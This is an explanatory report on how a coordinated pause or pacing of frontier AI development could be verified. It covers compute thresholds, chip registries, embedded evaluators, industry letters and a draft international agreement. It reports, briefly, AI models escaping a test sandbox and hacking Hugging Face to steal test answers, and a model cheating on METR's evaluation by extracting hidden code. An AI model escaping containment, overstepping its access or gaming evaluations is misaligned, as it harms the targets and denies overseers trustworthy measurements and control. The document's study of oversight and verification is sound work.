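# Verifying a coordinated halt to AI development

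## What a moratorium would have to prove

A moratorium on AI development is an agreed halt to specified kinds of AI work, either temporary or open-ended, that binds everyone who takes part. Researchers and campaigners have asked for one since at least 2023, mainly because they fear companies will build systems they can neither understand nor control. As of December 2026, no such halt is in force. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary US accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

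Trust is a large part of the difficulty. A developer that stops while a rival continues in secret gives up its position and gains little safety, so it has reason to keep going until it has good evidence that the others have stopped too. Verification means gathering enough evidence for one party to justifiably believe that another is keeping the rules.

### Training, chips and compute

Frontier developers are the organizations that build AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on the industry.)

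Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it does well on the training material. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. Both run on AI chips, processors specialized for this arithmetic, which companies install in data centers. Compute is the amount of calculation used or available for AI work. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

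OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database. The compute used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. An Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in actual training, so a run the size of Astra's would occupy about 270,000 of them for 100 days.

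That physical bulk is why most verification proposals start from compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that frontier developers need compute, that large clusters are easier to spot than data or algorithms, and that governments can withhold chips far more easily than ideas, which anyone can copy. Compute is also measurable, and few companies supply it. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Looking inside the models would be more direct, but the board judges that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak for one party to prove anything reliably to another.

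The term "recursive self-improvement" helps explain why the subject became urgent in 2026. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 4), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe it as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They wrote that AI had not reached that point, but that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that the process had begun across the industry. These statements conflict less than they appear to, because Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his description of that spectrum, which runs from AI writing code for filtering data, as it has for years, to AI building its successor with no human involvement.

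During a moratorium, a developer that secretly automates its research for half a year could come out much more than half a year ahead, because its lead may compound.

### Halting and pacing

The best-known early proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 22, 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In answers to questions about the letter, the institute (2023) explained that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market.

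No laboratory paused in response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. A year later, the institute's Anthony Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. The open letter included no way of checking a pause, though its signatories did ask for oversight and tracking of large pools of compute.

Pacing is a milder idea that means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and asks companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their failures. In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both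 infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The line between pacing AI development and halting it is not perfectly clean. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, and a temporary pause would be one way to do that. Olle Häggström (2026) sees a large difference between the two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he returns to an earlier post's comparison of Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to about 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. After reading Amodei's November essay, Häggström now considers that figure too generous and puts the proposed speed at 85.

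Verifying a slowdown in AI development depends on the same evidence as verifying a halt. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable successors. To confirm this, an outsider would have to know that the model exists, when its training ended, and what Anthropic's staff and AI agents did with it during those two weeks. A slowdown is in one respect harder to check than a halt. If all large training runs are banned, finding one proves a violation, but under a slowdown the verifier has to tell permitted work from forbidden work that may be going on in the same building.

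### The requirement

Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, said in the June report that a credible slowdown would need systems that let frontier developers verify that others around the world have stopped or slowed. Those systems would also have to ensure that nobody could use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret".

The second condition requires more than the first. Inspectors might visit every data center the participants declared, find nothing wrong, and still know nothing about an undeclared cluster.

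Favaro and Clark of Anthropic distinguish verifiability from a lower standard, detectability, which is roughly whether outsiders would notice a violation at all, and they think AI does badly even on that. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The inputs are general-purpose, so owning them proves little about intent, and a developer that continues while the others pause could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that states can build verification for complex technologies, but add that such arrangements took decades and that there will not be that much time with AI. The participants would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, because without those terms a verifier has no rule to compare the evidence with.

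Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if such systems existed and the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In February 2026 it had dropped an unconditional commitment never to train a system without a prior guarantee that its safety measures were adequate, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Nolan also notes that the June report appeared a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and some observers suspected that the company wanted to stir up interest. Its motive matters much less for judging the requirement than for judging Anthropic, because any participant would have to insist on the same requirement. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked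 the U.S. government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to build the missing tools.

### What a cheater could gain

A secret gain is an advantage that a participant builds by breaking the agreement without the others knowing. The most obvious kind is a training run larger than the rules permit. Agreements would normally set this limit as a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which an activity is monitored or banned. Outsiders already struggle to tell how large existing runs are. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

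A dangerous training run also doesn't have to be one of record size. On December 5, 2026, LessWrong user backslashN cited, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. At the H100 rate above, that would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, roughly a tenth of what Astra's estimated total would require. Another user replied that the disclosure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, a threshold based on the largest known runs could allow a model not far behind the ones those runs produce.

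A developer could also make less obvious gains by improving its algorithms. If it finds a training method that needs half as much compute for the same result, a limit of C operations allows it to do what used to take 2C. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies devote a lot of compute to experiments that show which training recipes work best before they commit to a long and expensive run. The article gives Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens without good recipes, because its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. An improved recipe can also be kept in a file, or in a researcher's memory, until the moratorium ends.

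A participant could instead stockpile undeclared chips, which do no harm in a warehouse but would let it start a large training run the day the agreement lapses or collapses. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers evaded export controls to bring $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. This is some evidence that chips can be moved in large quantities without the authorities' consent, though trade statistics revealed the pattern afterwards. Training data is easier to stockpile than chips. If an agreement bans training but allows inference, a developer can use its existing models to write and grade training data throughout the halt.

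The last kind of gain comes from an unreleased model that a company uses for its own research. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model it had not released. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overrate such help. The company did not tell the public what the model could do with software vulnerabilities until April 7. There was no agreement for Anthropic to break, but a rival counting product launches would have seen nothing in March, when the research teams were already working faster.

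### When cheating pays

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a standard problem in game theory. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but each lab does better for itself by continuing, whatever the others choose. Verification makes continuing risky, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large that risk must be to deter a lab.

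Suppose that a participant who cheats without being caught gains g, that one who is caught loses L, and that keeping the rules leaves a participant where it was, at zero. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − p) × g − p × L.

This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, once

p > g / (g + L).

If the gain g equals the loss L, the probability of detection must exceed 50%. If g is nine times L, it must exceed 90%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured g or L for an AI moratorium. Still, the formula shows that no single level of detection is good enough in general, since a system that catches 70% of cheats would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

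Recursive self-improvement raises the gain from cheating (g), possibly by a lot, if participants believe that the first to automate research will stay ahead permanently. It may also lower the loss from being caught (L), because a cheater who gets far enough ahead might be impossible to punish. A participant who believed both would want near-certain detection before trusting the others.

Inspectors must also detect a violation before the violator can use the gain. Suppose they have a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden training run, independent of earlier months. Their chance of having found it is 27% after three months and 52% after seven, and it takes 22 months to pass 90%. If the run takes three months, then p in the formula is 27%, no matter how thorough the later investigation is. Once the model is finished, its owner can copy the file, and nobody can undo the research it has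 already sped up.

Participants also act on how likely they believe detection to be. Even a strong verification system will not deter a cheater who underrates it or reassure honest participants who distrust it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board separates three uses of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting compliant parties demonstrate their compliance.

### The four questions

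Verifiers would first have to establish that they know of every AI chip that already exists. Watching only the best-known companies would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Any of the other users might rent or sell capacity to someone violating the moratorium.

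Any such inventory goes out of date quickly, so the verifiers must also be able to follow new chips from the factory to the data center. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With steady growth at that rate, about 60% of all the capacity ever installed is less than a year old. The concentration of compute in a few countries makes verification a little easier. Since 2022, 72% of global compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so these two governments could account for most of it if both were willing.

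A moratorium would also have to prove that the operators of known compute use it only as the rules allow. The same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a model at night, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) offers only estimates of how the top developers divide their capacity between research, training and inference. Because some developers rent most of their compute from cloud companies, a verifier would need to know what the renters are running as well as who owns the data centers.

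Finally, if an agreement prohibits some research, verifiers would have to establish that developers have stopped it. The 2023 letter would have left most research alone, but the draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a halt, would restrict some research as well as chips. Counting chips cannot show whether that research has stopped, because a new algorithm may come from small experiments on permitted machines or from a conversation. The evidence would have to come largely from auditors with access to the company and from employees whom the law protects when they report a breach. Automation may make some prohibited research detectable by monitoring chips, because AI agents use compute that human thought does not. However, their research would look much like ordinary inference from outside the data center.

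## The AI companies' case for making a verified pause possible

Some of the companies that a moratorium would bind are asking for the means to verify one. They argue that a developer that stops alone mostly changes who leads, and that the new leader may be less careful. Developers therefore have to stop together, and they should build the means to do so before they need them. If automated research speeds up AI progress as much as the companies fear, there will be no time to start building them once the danger is clear.

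The claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, to improve safety (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Competition seems to prevent long solo halts more than short ones, because a long halt would give a rival time to overtake.

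### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of the frontier companies published the letter on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks many people signed because of this distinction, since someone who considers a slowdown premature can still want the option. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

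A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,300 by August 4, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* by Gottheimer (2026), a congressman who supported the letter. Early signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced by Mowshowitz that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also backed the letter, according to Allwork.Space (2026).

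OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. SpaceX's AI division notably did not endorse it.

All this is good evidence that people inside the companies want the tools, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to use them. The signatories name no tool, budget or deadline. OpenAI's endorsement places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter understates the danger and that "security measures" and "oversight" would do little against an AI that was already improving itself. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures.

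### Amodei's three steps

On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the most detailed plan from the head of a frontier company.

Amodei gives two reasons for a change of mind about slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would let researchers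 greatly reduce the risk by studying how today's models go wrong.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others.
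2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements Amodei proposes for the third step, from most to least feasible. The first is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat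 fast", and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

The comparison with arms control works better for strategy than for verification, because inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can check research. The middle rung is easier to check, at least for models sold to the public, because anyone can see that a model has been released and ask for its test results.

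### Waits of 14, 60 and 90 days

In his November essay, Amodei proposes making the speed limit law, alongside mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and broader powers to pace the frontier. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He calls Anthropic's own 14-day wait "a first small step".

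The companies differ on how far this should go. Anthropic's June offer to pause alongside its rivals fits awkwardly with Amodei's November rejection of any pause. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI puts more weight on who decides. In a June policy document, it argued that elected governments should set the pace, though Altman said in September that OpenAI need not wait for legislation before addressing safety.

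Häggström finds the 14 days almost laughably short. If self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. The proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days over the same six generations. Both delays would be shorter if progress continued during the waits, which is possible because the rule would restrict only the newest model and staff could carry on with older ones.

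Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He favors SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and this is where he disagrees most sharply with Anthropic. Anthropic's argument assumes that if one company stopped alone, little would change except which company leads. But if a leading company shut down its frontier work and said publicly that it was too dangerous, governments might be alarmed enough to restrain the rest. No frontier company has tried this, so both predictions are largely guesswork.

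A legal wait would also need someone to decide which models trigger it. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, so METR treated neither number as a robust measurement. A developer that wanted to avoid a wait could use that uncertainty to argue that its new model was not significantly better than its last.

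### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluation used to depend heavily on the goodwill of the company under review. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but redacted nothing.

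Evaluators also often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or resist their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The same weakness matters for a moratorium, because a company can benefit secretly from a model it hasn't released.

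On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe more restrictive terms than METR's at Anthropic.

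| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and pre-approved employees | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests and transcripts |
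| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact non-public information | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

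In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its pilot is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce has at least secured the right to report which requests for access OpenAI declines, so readers of its report will know what it was not allowed to examine.

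### What an evaluator can confirm

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this works in practice. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

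Anthropic's reason is understandable, but it creates a problem for a moratorium. The other developers need reassurance, but they are the ones Anthropic least wants to show the evidence to, so they would have to accept METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence. OpenAI might accept it, since it has also given METR access. A foreign government that had no part in choosing METR would have much less reason to.

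With access like METR's at Anthropic, an evaluator could probably confirm that the company was keeping to its 14-day wait, provided that the usage logs are complete and the evaluator can search them. Cotra worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" a model's safety, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Her objection hardly applies to the wait, which evaluators can check against logs. But it does mean that they may find it easier to confirm that a pause is holding than that the conditions for ending it have been met.

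An evaluator at Anthropic cannot see projects at another company, in a government laboratory or on chips rented under a different name. Even inside a cooperating company, managers could keep a secret team off the systems that the evaluator may search, and narrower agreed access makes this easier. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a particular weakness, since rivals would most want to know about those models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but competitors will not see them.

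### Employees' freedom to report

If managers did hide a project, an employee might be the only person who could tell an evaluator. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three dispute this. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

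The public record does not show which account is right. Whichever one is, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before approaching an evaluator, and the terms of OpenAI's pilot do little to reassure them. If someone who is not on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to attest. OpenAI may have sound security reasons for these rules, but an employee who wants to report a forbidden project needs a way to do so without going through the company running it.

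Many employees were already cautious. On the first day, nearly a quarter of the people who signed the July letter (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, even though they were not yet asking their employers to change anything.

### The White House accord

On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the dates followed in December. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

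The pledges are voluntary and carry no penalties, and the auditors have no binding deadline. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, so a company could keep every pledge and still train new models as fast as it liked. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out a great deal of computing capacity, are not among the six. Still, the accord should bring auditors into Google, Meta and SpaceX, none of which joined OpenAI and Anthropic in endorsing the July letter when it came out. That would give those companies a start on verification if a pacing agreement ever followed.

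### Who would gain from a pause

Critics have suspected from the start that the companies want a pause for commercial reasons. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) collects their objections to the June report. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competitive landscape to protect its position, or to slow its competitors while it regrouped. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that the company was using talk of risk to bring in rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals.

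Amodei partly concedes the point about freezing the leaders in place. The September essay recommends coordinated pacing because it would give developers time to work on safety without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Those positions could cost Anthropic money, though they would not help a newcomer catch up.

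The objection matters for verification even if Anthropic's motives are good. If a moratorium locks in the current ranking, the company or country in third place has more reason to cheat than the one in first. A freeze on all training would strengthen that motive, while an agreement that capped capability and let those behind catch up to the cap would weaken it.

The June report also drew suspicion because it came so soon after Anthropic filed for a stock offering. The company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Altman had earlier dismissed its approach as "fear-based marketing". Five days after the report, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This did not break its word, because it had only offered to pause alongside others, but a company with no intention of pausing would also have released them.

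Later events make the stock offering a less convincing explanation for the whole movement. The July letter's first-day signers included 601 people who worked outside Anthropic. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" in September, and OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus questioned the evidence, calling the June report a "bait and switch" because it mostly described programmers working faster with AI tools under human supervision, which is far from AI that builds its own successor. METR's assessment has since added an outside view of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But because of the redactions, anyone who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating still has to take METR's word for much of it.

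## The case that a halt could be verified today by controlling AI chips

The frontier companies are asking for new verification tools, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think governments could verify a full halt with crude methods that already exist. Governments would have to station inspectors in data centers and switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete draft agreement along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe it would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) if governments adopted it at once.

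The argument starts from hardware, because frontier training needs thousands of chips that very few factories can make. Nobody has yet built a chip that can securely report what it is doing, but inspectors who know where the chips are can check their cables and power meters in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

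The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical limits.

### Limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the current frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art when Scher and colleagues were writing, took about three times the limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 940 times the limit. Companies could keep running such models, but nobody could train new ones at that scale.

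Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would report the run in advance and show its code, its training data and an estimate of its compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. It could also test finished models, which would help it notice if the same amount of compute had started to produce more capable ones. Developers would not have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

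A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. Inspectors cannot delete every copy, but changing one substantially still takes a lot of chips. This may be the most fragile limit, because the models it covers are already strong. Scher and colleagues warn that a new method that greatly improved models with little further training would put the agreement at major risk.

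They would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so compute has to serve as a stand-in.

### Registering and gathering the chips

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to check the training limits, so the draft requires each country to declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips). Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are joined by fast connections, or work together on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold, but many universities and startups would.

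Within 120 days, each country would have to find these clusters, list them in a register and bring them into declared facilities, which are data centers open to the verifiers' checks. The register would include each cluster's location, its connections, and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken and keep them.

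A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is, in private hands, once it had cameras and other monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would mostly have to move into bigger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Having fewer sites would reduce the number of inspectors needed and make it easier to cut the power if a government broke the agreement.

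Inspectors would have continuous access to declared facilities. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the results match the record. Governments already accept similar intrusions at nuclear facilities. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide.

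### How long a forbidden run would take

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limit on training. If N chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, a run of C operations takes

C / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
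| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate, about 10^15 FLOP/s, because they expect a cheater to train with low-precision numbers, which chips process faster. At that rate, all the times in the table are about 2.5 times shorter, and 16 chips would reach the banned threshold in two years instead of five. At either rate, a forbidden run would be very slow for an owner who stays under the 16-chip limit.

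Large sites, by contrast, would need inspectors or cameras around the clock. An operator with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run overnight, so weekly visits would be almost useless.

By the same arithmetic, the draft's timetable would let some clusters reach 10^24 FLOP before monitoring begins. Under an appendix, authorities would bring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would follow over two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the main text. Each deadline roughly matches the time that the smallest cluster in its group would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, but the largest can be almost ten times as fast. A cluster with 9,000 chips could go unmonitored until day 10 but would need only about three days to reach that total. This delay would matter less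 if governments had located the clusters above 1,000 before the agreement took effect, as the appendix recommends.

Someone could also spread a training run across many small clusters. A hundred groups of 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft would treat them as one cluster and require their owner to register it, but a cheater would not register it, and each site would look legal on its own.

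### What other limits would allow

MIRI's limit is the lowest of the four compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. Crossing it would bring "higher scrutiny", which sounds milder than a ban, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, and Barten list it as a ban. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a license from 10^25.

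A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not stop any known model, even GPT-6 Astra, which falls just short of it. The two proposals that use this figure also cap processing speed, and the caps may matter more than the ban. Miotti and colleagues set their cap at 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 10,000 H100s at their theoretical maximum. A cluster of that size would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, so the largest cluster it allows could reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months.

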